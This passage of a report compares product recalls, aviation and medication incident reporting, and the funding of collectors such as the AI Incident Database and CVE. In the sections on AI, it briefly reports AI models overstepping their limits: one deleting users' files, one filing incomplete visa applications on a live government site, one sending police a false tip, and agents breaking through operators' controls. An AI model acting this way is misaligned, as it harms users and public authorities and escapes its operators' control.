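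Neither warning led to action. In September 2000 NHTSA's head, Sue Bailey, told a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives that an official had written a memo analysing the email. She later corrected this. The official had written the memo in August 2000, when NHTSA was trying to reconstruct what had happened, and did not remember receiving the email. NHTSA had no record of the telephone calls.

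Bailey argued that State Farm's cases amounted to only two or three a year, when Firestone had made more than 40 million of the tyres over the period. This comparison was misleading because the cases included only claims that Boyden had found among one insurer's customers, while many companies insured the cars fitted with the 40 million tyres. An average across all the tyres also hid the worst ones. In 2000 Ford, whose Explorer came with many of these tyres, finally obtained Firestone's claims data and sorted it by factory, production month, tyre type and vehicle. A high proportion of the failures involved tyres from one factory in Decatur, Illinois.

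NHTSA did not have most of the evidence. By 2 May 2000 it knew of 90 complaints, while Firestone had received 772 claims in 1999 alone. Companies did not have to report claims or lawsuits. Ford and Firestone had been settling lawsuits over the tyres since at least 1996, but neither the companies nor the plaintiffs' lawyers told NHTSA. Ford had also replaced tyres in the Gulf states in 1999, but the law did not require it to tell NHTSA about action taken abroad.

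Ford's chief executive, Jacques Nasser, testified that Ford had checked NHTSA's data for a pattern and found nothing. The regulator's incomplete records therefore helped reassure the company. According to Public Citizen, a consumer group, Firestone's own documents showed a large jump in tread-separation claims in 1997 and 1998.

The turning point was a television report in February 2000, when the Houston station KHOU linked tread failures to fatal Explorer crashes. Time (2001) recounted that complaints to NHTSA then spiked and the agency acted in May. Firestone announced a recall in August. Nasser told the House that the station's staff "deserve a medal" because they had made Ford ask different questions.

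Some members of Congress blamed NHTSA's budget, and its defects and recalls office had only 47 staff. Bailey put more weight on the missing claims data. Both problems probably slowed the investigation, but neither fully explains the response to Boyden's email, because Bailey agreed that NHTSA could have opened an initial assessment in 1998 and begun asking questions.

Congress responded with the TREAD Act, which requires manufacturers to send NHTSA early-warning data. Safety Research & Strategies' *The Number of Tire Age Recommendations Grows* attributes a later recall of 250,000 Bridgestone tyres to such data, though Bridgestone estimated that only 27,000 were still in use. NHTSA resisted calls to publish all the early-warning data, arguing that doing so would have a "chilling effect".

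### Rock 'n Play: data released by mistake

In 2009, Fisher-Price began selling the Rock 'n Play, a padded sleeper that held a baby at an angle. Paediatricians advise that babies sleep on a firm, flat surface. On an incline, a baby's head can fall forward and block the airway, or the baby can roll over and suffocate against the padding.

On 5 April 2019, the CPSC and Fisher-Price jointly warned that ten babies had died in the sleeper since 2015. All ten were at least three months old and had rolled over while unrestrained. The CPSC and Fisher-Price told parents to stop using the sleeper once a baby reached three months or could roll over, but it stayed on sale.

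Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products and earns much of its income from subscribers, had asked the CPSC for data on infant deaths. The CPSC normally removes manufacturers' names from such data because of section 6(b), but this time it left them in by mistake, so Consumer Reports could link deaths to a particular sleeper. On 8 April it reported at least 32 deaths, including some of babies younger than three months, and called for a recall. The American Academy of Pediatrics also called for a recall the next day. On 12 April Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million sleepers.

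The CPSC's inquiry began before the article was published, as the joint warning shows. But the article undermined the reasoning behind that warning, because an age limit was not enough if younger babies were dying too. The recall came four days after publication, which is strong evidence that the article at least hastened it, although the paediatricians' statement probably helped.

The 32 deaths alone could not prove that the sleeper was more dangerous than a cot. More than 3,000 American babies die suddenly in their sleep each year, and some of those deaths would occur in any popular product. The case for a recall also depended on medical knowledge of how an inclined seat can obstruct breathing.

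The recall did not reach every home. When the CPSC and Fisher-Price repeated it in 2023, they had reports of about 100 deaths, at least eight of them after the original recall. By then, Congress had banned inclined sleepers for infants.

### Why some reports led to a recall

In both cases, naming the product was necessary but not enough. Boyden had named Firestone, and the CPSC had the Rock 'n Play's name in its files long before the public saw it alongside the full number of deaths.

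Comparable counts made the reports harder to dismiss. State Farm's 20 cases looked small against 40 million tyres, but Firestone's claims data became much more informative once Ford could compare factories and tyre types. NHTSA also found that some tyres outside the recall had tread-separation rates at least as high as those of recalled tyres, and asked Goodyear for data on similar tyres. Readers could compare the count of 32 Rock 'n Play deaths with the ten in the official warning.

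Publicity put pressure on the companies, and in the Firestone case it also gave investigators more cases to examine. Drivers who had blamed a failed tyre on bad luck learned that it might be part of a pattern and that NHTSA wanted to hear from them, so they filed complaints.

Both recalls were formally voluntary, though each company faced a regulator that could eventually order one. Bailey said that NHTSA needed a complete investigation before it could order a recall, and that investigations typically took about 16 months. The CPSC can order a recall after a formal hearing, but the company can then fight the order in court. Teresa Murray, a consumer advocate, said in Kiowa County Press' *Arizona consumer watchdogs warn of increasing product recalls* that going to court takes years, though she slightly overstated the limit by saying that the CPSC "cannot force a recall" without doing so. If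 a company refuses to recall a product, the CPSC usually issues a public warning in the meantime.

Firestone's second recall shows how the threat can lead a company to recall more products. In August 2000 the company refused to add more tyres to its first recall, so NHTSA warned drivers directly and kept investigating. In 2001 NHTSA made an initial decision, set out in an engineering report, that certain Wilderness AT tyres made before May 1998 had a safety defect. Firestone then agreed to recall more of them.

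The warnings in these two famous cases proved justified, but the cases do not show how many similar warnings were false alarms. They are therefore not a good reason for a regulator to investigate every cluster of 20 complaints. They do support recording each warning and checking whether later reports fit it.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

No US agency is responsible for turning complaints about a general-purpose AI model into a recall. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer withdraw such a model, but not on the basis of complaints alone. An AI developer that ignores a body collecting failure reports therefore faces a weaker threat of recall than Firestone did, even if a law requires the developer to report serious incidents to a government.

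Defects are also harder to define in a general-purpose AI model, because it has no fixed use. A tyre has one main use, and a tread that peels off at speed is a failure whoever is driving. But the same description of a poison might be harmless in a crime novel and dangerous in a conversation with someone planning a murder. Before calculating a failure rate, an investigator would have to choose which uses to include, and developers could reasonably dispute the choice.

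A recall is a less precise remedy for an AI model than for a tyre. A driver can fit another brand, but withdrawing GPT-5.6 because it deleted some users' files would also have taken it away from people who used it only to edit text. Developers can often restrict one feature or add a safeguard instead. A developer can completely withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, whereas parents kept using recalled infant sleepers for years. Developers cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

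Product regulators can obtain production figures, while collectors of AI reports usually lack figures on use. Many of the harms reported to these collectors, such as a lawyer citing an invented case, also never reach an emergency department. A hospital may record that a patient fell from a ladder, but it has no routine reason to record that a patient followed a chatbot's advice.

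## What makes people and companies willing to report?

American pilots, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA more than 100,000 safety reports a year. Filing is voluntary, and many of the reports describe the sender's own mistakes. When the US aviation regulator tried to collect the same information itself in 1975, it reportedly received nothing for six months. Much the same people were making much the same mistakes, but the terms for reporting them were different.

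### Why pilots would not write to the regulator

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain ridge while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that United warned its own pilots but that no system existed for warning other airlines. *Secret is safe*, an article from the private pilots' association AOPA, reports that United had also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which did not know what to do with the information.

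The FAA opened a reporting programme in spring 1975. It offered to waive discipline for people who promptly reported an incident, unless it involved a crime, an accident, recklessness or gross negligence. But the FAA could fine pilots and suspend their licences, so pilots who reported their own mistakes had to trust its promise that enforcement staff would not use the reports against them. The pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the reports.

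The FAA therefore asked NASA to take over. NASA did aviation research and had no power to punish anyone. It opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on 15 April 1976. The system received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early account of the scheme.

The change of recipient was probably the main reason, though NASA also promised strict confidentiality. The contrast does show that an offer of leniency was not enough by itself. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard drew a similar lesson from running the ASRS. Reynard thought a reporting system needed "use immunity", a promise not to use the report against the person who filed it, but could succeed without "transactional immunity", which spares that person the penalty even if the evidence comes from elsewhere.

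### The terms of the ASRS

NASA's aviation safety report form has a strip at the top for the reporter's name and contact details. NASA stamps the strip with the date and mails it back to the reporter without keeping a copy. Staff also delete the names of other people and companies from the report. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) says the FAA will not ask NASA for anything that would identify those involved, and federal rules bar the FAA from using the reports in enforcement.

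The FAA can still act if it learns of a violation some other way, such as from radar data. In that case the pilot can produce the stamped strip. The FAA may record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
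- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

These terms are stricter than the original ones, which the FAA tightened in 1979 after a dispute over whether reporters should escape penalties at all. Reynard believed that the original, broader waiver would eventually have ended the programme.

The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA forwards accident reports, with the names still on them, to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. Reports of crimes go to the FAA and the Justice Department.

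Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Most have worked as pilots, controllers or mechanics, and NASA does not let them also work for the FAA or an airline. They may call the reporter for details before returning the identification strip, but they may not contact anyone else to check the story. If a report describes a hazard, such as a confusing taxiway sign, they can alert whoever can fix it. Selected reports, about 7% of the total according to AOPA, go into a public database.

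NASA also makes an effort to reply to people who report. In Reynard's time, it sent each reporter the strip with a thank-you letter, blank forms for future reports and the latest safety newsletter. Reynard expected most people to stop reporting if they saw no results. *Trusting the Process* (Pierobon, 2026) likewise argues that voluntary reporting depends on people believing it will produce a meaningful response.

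### Does the ASRS make flying safer?

The ASRS succeeds at collecting reports. It received about 400 a month in its first days. In 2025 it averaged about 11,000 a month, according to AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip, Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025). By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts.

The ASRS's effect on safety is harder to establish. NASA credits it with contributing to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans non-essential activity during critical stages of flight. In another case, pilots complained of blinding glare from a solar power plant in the California desert. The ASRS sent out an alert, and the plant's mirrors were eventually repositioned, which ended most of the glare. But NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

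The best figures concern what recipients did with the alerts. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Connell, 2016) counts 2,212 alerts from 2006 to 2015, which received 939 responses. In 21% of the responses, the recipient had acted because of the alert, and in another 11% it had begun to. Those roughly 300 responses mean that at most 14% of the alerts led to action that NASA knew about, though some recipients may have fixed the problem without replying. Another 15% of the responses described action that had begun before the alert arrived, and 22% disputed the facts, which is unsurprising when analysts cannot verify a report.

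The strongest evidence against relying on such a system comes from Reagan National Airport in Washington, where an army helicopter and an airliner collided on 29 January 2025, killing 67 people. Christie (2025), in *Pilots warned of safety concerns at Reagan National Airport for decades*, found at least 15 ASRS reports of aeroplanes and helicopters flying alarmingly close to each other near the airport. The earliest, from 1991, described "an accident waiting to happen."

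The FAA had plenty of other evidence. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) describes 85 reports of such close calls in a separate programme for airline staff between February 2020 and October 2024, or about 18 a year. Radar data showed helicopters on two routes coming within 500 feet of airliners more than five times a month. These figures measure slightly different things, but they suggest that voluntary reports captured only some of the danger. After a near collision in 2013, controllers at the airport proposed moving or closing part of the helicopter route, but the FAA did not adopt the idea.

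Pilots and controllers had therefore been willing to report, and the failure came after they did. NASA can pass on a warning but cannot make the FAA analyse it or close a route. Almost three decades earlier, Corrie (1997) noted in *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* that a joint FAA and NASA review had found room for improvement in the alert process.

### Medication errors and the makers of medicines

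The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit, collects reports of medication errors from nurses, pharmacists and other practitioners. It cannot protect them from an employer or licensing board, so it relies more than the ASRS does on practitioners wanting to prevent the error from happening again.

Many of these errors begin with the product. *MERP Annual Review Exposes How Manufacturer Labeling/Quality Issues Impact Medication Safety*, from ISMP's parent organisation ECRI, found manufacturer-related issues in 43.2% of the events it reviewed, including confusing labels, poor packaging and defective products. For example, a barcode printed in white on a clear bag may not scan, and a busy nurse may give the medicine anyway. This breaks a rule, but disciplining the nurse would leave the same bag in use. Reports are voluntary, so the 43.2% is a poor guide to medication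 errors in general.

ISMP uses the reports to issue public warnings and to press manufacturers and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for changes. It publishes a list of drug names that people often confuse, with capital letters to make similar names look different, as in "hydrALAZINE" and "hydrOXYzine". ECRI's *Updated ISMP List of Often Confused Drug Names Now Available* describes a revision that added more than 80 pairs. The FDA works with ISMP and can revise a label or consider changing a brand name, according to its *Medication Errors Related to CDER-Regulated Drug Products*.

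In one such change, the heart drug amrinone was renamed inamrinone because people confused it with amiodarone, another heart drug, according to Healio's *Drug names* (2012). It is not clear how much ISMP contributed to the change. Unlike a warning, a new name protects patients even if their practitioners have never heard of the problem.

### McGregor's explanation for AI

AI developers have no equivalent of the ASRS in routine use. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would build their own incident collections and share them. In McGregor's view, the legal risk that deters companies arises because a person who sues for damages has to establish a harm, and an incident record by definition describes one. A detailed and honest account of the causes makes a record most useful, but it also gives the opposing lawyers the most help.

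This fear has grown as courts have begun to treat software as a product that can be defective. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. McGregor notes that many companies instead collect "incident analogues", such as complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". The different label probably offers limited protection, since courts can also demand bug reports.

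Governments have long coordinated information about security vulnerabilities, and according to McGregor, companies mostly accept this because attackers are a common enemy. A public collection of harms from AI products, however, would expose powerful companies to lawsuits. McGregor therefore advises governments to start with AI security incidents and broaden the scope later.

Events in 2026 fit the government half of this account fairly well. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary guidance that US security and standards agencies published in October on incidents in which an advanced AI agent breaks through its operator's controls. The agencies started with a subject close to security rather than with injured consumers.

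McGregor's explanation fits companies less well, because some developers did volunteer embarrassing information. Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website, and that a model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. In both cases, however, a public authority already held the evidence and no one appears to have been injured. A better test would be whether companies volunteer failures that seriously hurt a customer and that nobody else could have discovered. We would expect few such disclosures if McGregor is right, but a lack of them could also mean that such failures are rare.

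### When reporting is worth it

A simple inequality brings these considerations together. A company that cares only about its own costs and benefits will report a failure if:

B + pF > c + qL

B is the benefit of reporting, such as goodwill or help with a fix, and c is the cost of preparing the report. If the company stays silent, p is the chance that the failure comes out anyway, and F is the extra penalty for having concealed it. If the company reports, q is the chance that someone uses the report against it in court, and L includes only the losses that the report adds. L is small if injured customers would have won their case without the report.

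Suppose a developer discovers that its chatbot has given several users dangerous medical advice. The developer estimates B at $50,000, c at $20,000, p at 10%, F at $2 million, q at 5% and L at $10 million. The left side comes to $250,000 and the right side to $520,000, so it doesn't report the problem. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time, except in the fifth row, where two change. All the numbers are invented.

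| Situation | B + pF | c + qL | Report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $250,000 | $520,000 | No |
| Confidentiality cuts q to 1% | $250,000 | $120,000 | Yes |
| Partial immunity cuts L to $4 million | $250,000 | $220,000 | Yes |
| A legal duty to report raises F to $6 million | $650,000 | $520,000 | Yes |
| The same duty, but p is only 2% | $170,000 | $520,000 | No |
| Better outside detection raises p to 25% | $550,000 | $520,000 | Yes |

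Confidentiality lowers q, and in this example it must bring q below 2.3%. A collector's promise of confidentiality may not do that if a court can order the collector to hand over its files. NASA avoids this problem by keeping no record of who filed an ordinary report, but that is harder with AI failures because a useful report often identifies the model and therefore the developer.

Immunity usually lowers the legal risk of reporting. The waiver offered by the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) instead makes staying silent riskier, because a pilot receives it only by filing a report. If a pilot sees a 20% chance that the FAA will learn of a mistake, and a suspension would cost $10,000, then the expected cost of staying silent is $2,000, which far outweighs the effort of filling in a form. Pilots also seem to report for reasons other than self-protection, since the Aircraft Owners and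 Pilots Association says that about 42% of reports have nothing to do with broken rules.

A mandatory duty to report raises the penalty for concealing a failure, but it has little force if nobody is likely to discover a violation. Independent collectors make discovery more likely by giving users, researchers and journalists somewhere to send evidence. They can therefore make developers more forthcoming even if no developer ever reports to them.

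The inequality's main weakness is that it treats a company as a single person. An engineer may want to report a failure that the legal department doesn't want disclosed. McGregor suggests that companies' lawyers should help turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make a company's products safer, but competitors would learn nothing from it unless the company shared those requirements.

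### What individuals want from a report

For someone outside the company, the benefit B can be money, credit, attention or help with their own problem, and each attracts different kinds of reports.

Bug bounties suit skilled researchers who would otherwise spend their time on something else. They also direct those researchers towards whatever the company has agreed to pay for, which rarely includes reports of discrimination or misinformation. Payment can also attract worthless reports. A report with a 1% chance of earning $2,000 is worth $20 on average, which is too little for three hours of a person's work but plenty if an AI model can write the report for a dollar. This helps to explain the flood of AI-generated reports that bounty programmes faced in 2026.

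Crediting the finder, such as by naming them in a CERT/CC note, costs a collector almost nothing, and a record of good finds can help a researcher get a job or clients. Credit also encourages careful reporting, because a false report damages the finder's reputation. But it gives little incentive to a nurse or a student who never expects to find another flaw.

Publicizing a failure can get a quick answer, as Shumer's post about GPT-5.6 did. The student who complained on OpenAI's forum of losing 700 gigabytes had no such audience, and people with few followers can't count on getting an answer this way. Failures that make a good story also tend to get more attention than those that do the most damage.

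People harmed by an AI failure often want redress, such as their files back, compensation, an apology or at least an explanation. That gives them a strong reason to persist when a form is long or a company doesn't reply, and they may be the only witnesses to the failure. But redress requires somebody to deal with their particular case. A body that removes names and looks for patterns can't do that, and should tell people so before they write a report.

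### Does confidentiality hide failures from victims?

NASA (2021) states that the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is neither a whistleblowing system nor an accountability system. The ASRS removes the names of airlines as well as pilots, so passengers cannot use its reports to avoid a careless airline. This lack of accountability is a more serious problem for AI, where the reporter might be a large company rather than a pilot afraid of losing a licence. Under a confidential scheme, a developer could report a failure, receive protection and leave injured users unaware that its product was to blame.

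Defenders of confidentiality can reply that victims lose nothing from it if the person reporting would otherwise have stayed silent, and the FAA's experience in 1975 suggests that this is often the case. A confidential system can also publish the hazard while withholding the names of the people who reported it. NASA had done this with the warnings about Reagan National, which is why ABC News could find them within a week of the crash.

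The case for protecting reporters is convincing for near misses but much weaker once somebody has been hurt. Aviation roughly follows this division, since an accident ends the reporter's protection and the NTSB investigates in public. The same division would make sense for AI. It would also encourage reports that carry the least legal risk for developers, because few people have grounds to sue over a failure that injured nobody. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends a similar mixture of trials of safe harbors for candid, early reports, mandatory reporting of near misses, and independent investigations of the most serious events.

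The line between an accident and a near miss is harder to draw for AI. A plane crash is obvious, but a developer may report dangerous medical advice as a near miss and learn months later that a user had followed it. One solution is to protect the report but not the underlying facts, so that an injured user can still demand the chat logs and sue. Similarly, the FAA won't use a pilot's report against the pilot but can still act on radar data.

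That still leaves users who never suspect that a chatbot harmed them. Similarly, many helicopter operators near Reagan National did not know that their aircraft had set off collision warnings in airliners. One changed its procedures when it found out. The NTSB has since recommended that the FAA promptly notify everyone involved in such an event. An AI collector could make protection conditional on the developer telling the affected users, which would inform the people with the most at stake without publishing the report.

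## Who pays for collectors, and what does the money change?

Whoever pays for a collector's editors, servers and investigators can usually stop paying, attach conditions or ask to see results before everyone else. There is good evidence that this power affected a collector's work in several cases, but in others critics can point only to a motive and not to anything the collector did differently.

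### Grants and donated work at the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database started at the Partnership on AI, whose members included large AI developers, and then relied heavily on foundation grants and donated time. Its largest known grant is $550,000 from the Waking Up Foundation, dated to 2022 in *Responsible Ai Collaborative*, Granted AI's profile of the database's parent organisation. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended another $100,000 to maintain the database.

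*RAIC Holds First All-Hands Meeting* (Schwartz, 2022) counted seven staff in July 2022, four of them engineers and some part-time. If they each cost an average of $50,000 a year (an invented figure), the two grants would have covered them for less than two years.

The Collaborative's tax filings do not show what the database costs. Cause IQ's *Responsible AI Collaborative* lists no revenue, expenses, assets or employees for 2023, but according to the filings, all expenses went through a fiscal sponsor, the Players Philanthropy Fund. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives and spends money for another project.

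According to an older staff page from the AI Incident Database, its executive director in 2022, Neama Dadkhahnikoo, was a volunteer who also worked as a product manager at Google. This was a clear conflict of interest, because Google's products appear in the database. A grant adviser from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, attended board meetings as an observer. There is no sign that either person influenced an entry.

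Grants influenced what the Collaborative built. Its 2023 award from the Mozilla Technology Fund was part of a round for AI auditing tools, and the Mozilla Foundation described a checklist of AI risks as the centrepiece of the work. The database's main menu linked to risk checklists in 2024 but not in 2026. The editors may have dropped the link for reasons unrelated to money, but small non-profits often struggle to maintain features after the grants that funded them end.

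In February 2024 the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of UL Research Institutes, took over development of the AI Incident Database's software. The Responsible AI Collaborative kept control of the data, according to the database's *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future* (2024). Neither that announcement nor UL Research Institutes' *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents* mentions money. But the database's *About* page credits the institute with "substantial support" and lists among the institute's people all four engineers who worked for the Collaborative in 2022.

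The two organisations have other ties. McGregor helped start the institute, and one of the Collaborative's three voting board members, Kristian Hammond, founded a university research centre that UL funds. The partnership gives UL no formal say over which incidents the editors accept, but the Collaborative would struggle to maintain the database's software if UL left.

Editing depends on even fewer people. The same page credits one editor, Atherton, with submitting 902 new incidents, nearly six times as many as all anonymous contributors combined. If the Collaborative could no longer keep Atherton, the number of new records would probably fall sharply, and readers might mistake the drop for an improvement in AI safety.

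### The offer to compliance companies

The AI Incident Database (AIID) became more expensive to run as it became more popular. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) reported over 400,000 active users in 2025. That November, the site sent out enough data for nearly 80,000 copies of the whole database, or about 2,700 a day. Traffic then exceeded the servers' free capacity, and hosting costs jumped in December. McGregor suspected that some of the visitors were AI agents, which use up capacity but are unlikely to donate.

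McGregor wrote that philanthropic money does not suit maintaining a project, and invited funders to prove this wrong. Foundations often prefer new work with a clear end, whereas hosting must be paid for every month. The Waking Up Foundation and Open Philanthropy did give grants to maintain the database, but these are fixed sums that eventually run out.

McGregor hoped instead to raise lasting income from companies that sell governance, risk and compliance services, which help businesses follow rules and avoid costly failures. Some companies were already paying Google to reach the database's readers. A search for its web address returned a first page full of advertisements, and McGregor suggested that the advertisers sponsor the database directly.

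The offer was a one-year trial for a small group of AI safety and compliance organisations. Sponsors would get "direct input into the development of the database", early and guaranteed access to incident data, and opportunities for joint branding.

Trustible, which sells AI governance software, announced that it was leading the database's first group of sponsors (Trustible, 2026). Its customers can see the database's records in Trustible's product and receive alerts about the models and suppliers they use. Trustible promised to have no role in editorial decisions, including which incidents the database accepts and how editors assess them. The announcement did not give the size of Trustible's contribution or name another sponsor. In June, McGregor was still asking readers for donations.

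Input into "development" is compatible with Trustible's promise if the input covers only software and the general design of labels. Even such limited input could matter, because labels determine which customers receive an alert. Alarming incidents help a compliance company sell its services, but it might prefer that its own customers not appear in the database. Either motive could distort the records, though nobody has shown that either has.

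An outsider who knew some of Trustible's customers could look for such a bias using the OECD's monitor, which collects news stories independently. They could take the monitor's incidents involving those customers and calculate what share also appeared in the AI Incident Database, before and after the sponsorship began. Comparing the change in that share with the change for other companies would help to separate favouritism from a general change in editing.

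### One government contract behind CVE

Government money can support a much larger operation, and McGregor has argued that governments should collect AI safety statistics themselves. McGregor told Bloomberg Government, in *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, that without such figures people will blame even the most responsible company for harm caused by the least responsible one. But government funding can also be unreliable, as users of CVE, the numbering system for software flaws, learned in April 2025.

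CISA pays MITRE to run CVE. On 15 April, MITRE confirmed that the funding would lapse the next day. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* (2025) put the contract's value at $57.8 million. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025), MITRE planned to keep the existing list online but add no new flaws. Yosry Barsoum, a MITRE vice-president, warned of harm to national vulnerability databases, security tools, emergency response and critical infrastructure.

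CISA extended the contract that night, as Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reported. The extension used an option already in the contract and lasted 11 months, until 16 March 2026.

Accounts differ on why a single agency, CISA, came within hours of stopping new entries in a system used worldwide. CISA said there had been "no funding issue" and blamed contract administration, while MeriTalk called it a paperwork error. But Barsoum wrote that CISA had "identified incremental funding", which suggests that somebody had to find money. Pete Allor, a member of the CVE board, later said that the programme had competed with others for what was left in CISA's budget.

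Allor and other board members set up the CVE Foundation to explore ways of running the programme without relying on one government. Security Boulevard's *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program's 'Quality Era'* (2025) describes their concern that this dependence threatened CVE's survival and neutrality. CISA replied that private organisations "face conflicts of interest" and put shareholder value ahead of national security. This is a reasonable objection to a software company running CVE, but a non-profit foundation has no shareholders. Vendors could still gain influence over it through donations.

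CISA accepted that CVE needed more than one source of income, and in September 2025 one of its officials, Nick Andersen, spoke of bringing in other governments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* proposed that governments, philanthropies and industry all contribute. With several funders, CVE would be in less danger if one signed its funding agreement late, although each might try to leave the others to pay.

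The CVE programme avoided a feared second funding crisis. In January 2026 its board learned that there would be "no funding cliff in March". CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract and that CVE appeared to have a protected place in CISA's budget. But an anonymous source close to the programme called the agreement "a mystery contract with a mystery number", and MITRE refused a board member's repeated requests to see it, citing legal protections.

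Other organisations had begun to prepare for the possible loss of CVE. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, launched its own system for identifying vulnerabilities, and the security company VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the supply stopped. There has reportedly been talk of changing an EU law on product security to refer to an ENISA identifier instead of CVE. Some duplication is useful as a backup, but too much would bring back the confusion that CVE was meant to end.

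Congress has considered giving the CVE programme a firmer legal basis. DiMolfetta's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (2026) reported in June on a proposed addition to the 2027 defence bill. By August, officials were warning against rules that would make it harder for CVE to adapt, according to DiMolfetta's *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). A firmer legal basis would make CVE harder to abandon quietly, but it would not guarantee money, because Congress decides on spending separately.

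On 23 September 2026 CISA published a framework for what it calls CVE's "Quality Era", covering governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records (Starks 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). The workload is growing quickly, with 96,000 new entries forecast for 2026, about twice the 2025 total (O'Flaherty 2026, *CISA's CVE program shake-up*).

Specialists who spoke to Starks supported the plan's aims but doubted parts of it. Tom Alrich, who works on software identifiers, objected that it would do nothing about the growing share of records that lack a machine-readable name for the affected software. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck said CISA could already measure many of the proposed signs of success but does not share the results. Because neither the contract nor these measurements are public, outsiders have little way to judge what the government's money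 buys. Some also question whether CISA should remain in charge while its budget is shrinking.

### When members pay for warnings

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which US states and local governments use to share information about cyberattacks, lost its federal funding in September 2025. The Center for Internet Security, the non-profit that runs MS-ISAC, turned to membership fees. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner announced plans for a bill that would authorise $50 million a year from the 2027 financial year (Edwards, 2026, *Senate Bill Seeks to Restore Funding for Cyber Information-Sharing Program*).

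Fees are a particular problem when a collector's members also supply its reports. A small town that leaves to save money stops receiving warnings, and the remaining members may stop hearing about attacks on that town. The towns least able to pay may also have the weakest defences, so the collector could lose some of its most useful reports. These effects are plausible but unmeasured.

CERT/CC tried a different form of membership in 2001, when it helped found the Internet Security Alliance. Companies paid to join, and CERT/CC gave them early warnings about security threats. This brought in private money and let members protect their networks sooner, which could also help their customers.

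Critics objected that access to safety information now depended on the ability to pay. The government already funded CERT/CC, and researchers had often reported flaws to it for free, yet companies outside the alliance had to wait for the information.

Selling early warnings also gives a collector a reason to delay the public ones, because an early warning is worth buying only while other people do not have it. CERT/CC adopted its 45-day deadline in October 2000, before the alliance existed, so membership fees cannot explain that choice. The fees could have made CERT/CC less willing to shorten the deadline later, but this is only a suspicion.

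The AI Incident Database's offer of early access gives sponsors little more than convenience, because its records mostly come from published news. Early access to unpublished flaws is riskier, since a company could use it to protect itself before its competitors can. The database's offer would carry much more of this risk if the database began to accept confidential reports from developers.

### Readers, vendors and investigators

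Consumer Reports gets much of its income from subscribers and does not accept advertising, so a manufacturer cannot punish it by pulling ads. Its 2019 article on the Rock 'n Play fits the idea that reader funding makes a collector more willing to name companies.

But an organisation doesn't need reader funding to name a company. KHOU, the commercial Houston station that linked Firestone tyres to fatal crashes, sold advertising. Subscribers can also affect which products a tester examines. Subscribers have an obvious interest in cars and baby sleepers, but fewer would pay to learn about software that a welfare agency uses to assess claims. A collector of AI failures that relied on subscribers might neglect people who never chose the system that harmed them.

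Companies pay HackerOne and Bugcrowd to handle reports of flaws in their products. This has a well-documented effect on which reports are accepted, because each customer writes the rules for its own programme. OpenAI, for example, excludes problems with a model's behaviour from its bounty programme on Bugcrowd. A company that has agreed to pay for reports may also handle them faster than one that receives an unexpected email, but not if worthless submissions fill the queue.

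A platform could also be less willing to publish reports about a customer that pays it. CERT/CC did not depend on payments from MS-Agent's vendor, and it published the flaw in MS-Agent without a statement from that vendor. This does not prove that HackerOne or Bugcrowd would have suppressed the same report.

| Main payer | Example | Documented effect | Suspected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | AI Incident Database | Awards favour particular projects | Neglect of routine editing |
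| Government | CVE | New entries nearly stopped in 2025 | Reluctance to embarrass the sponsor |
| Sponsors | AI Incident Database | Early access offered to sponsors | Gentler treatment of sponsors' customers |
| Members | Internet Security Alliance | Paying companies warned first | Slower warnings to the public |
| Subscribers | Consumer Reports | Independence from advertisers | Neglect of products subscribers don't buy |
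| Companies reported on | HackerOne, Bugcrowd | Customers decide which reports qualify | Less publication of embarrassing flaws |

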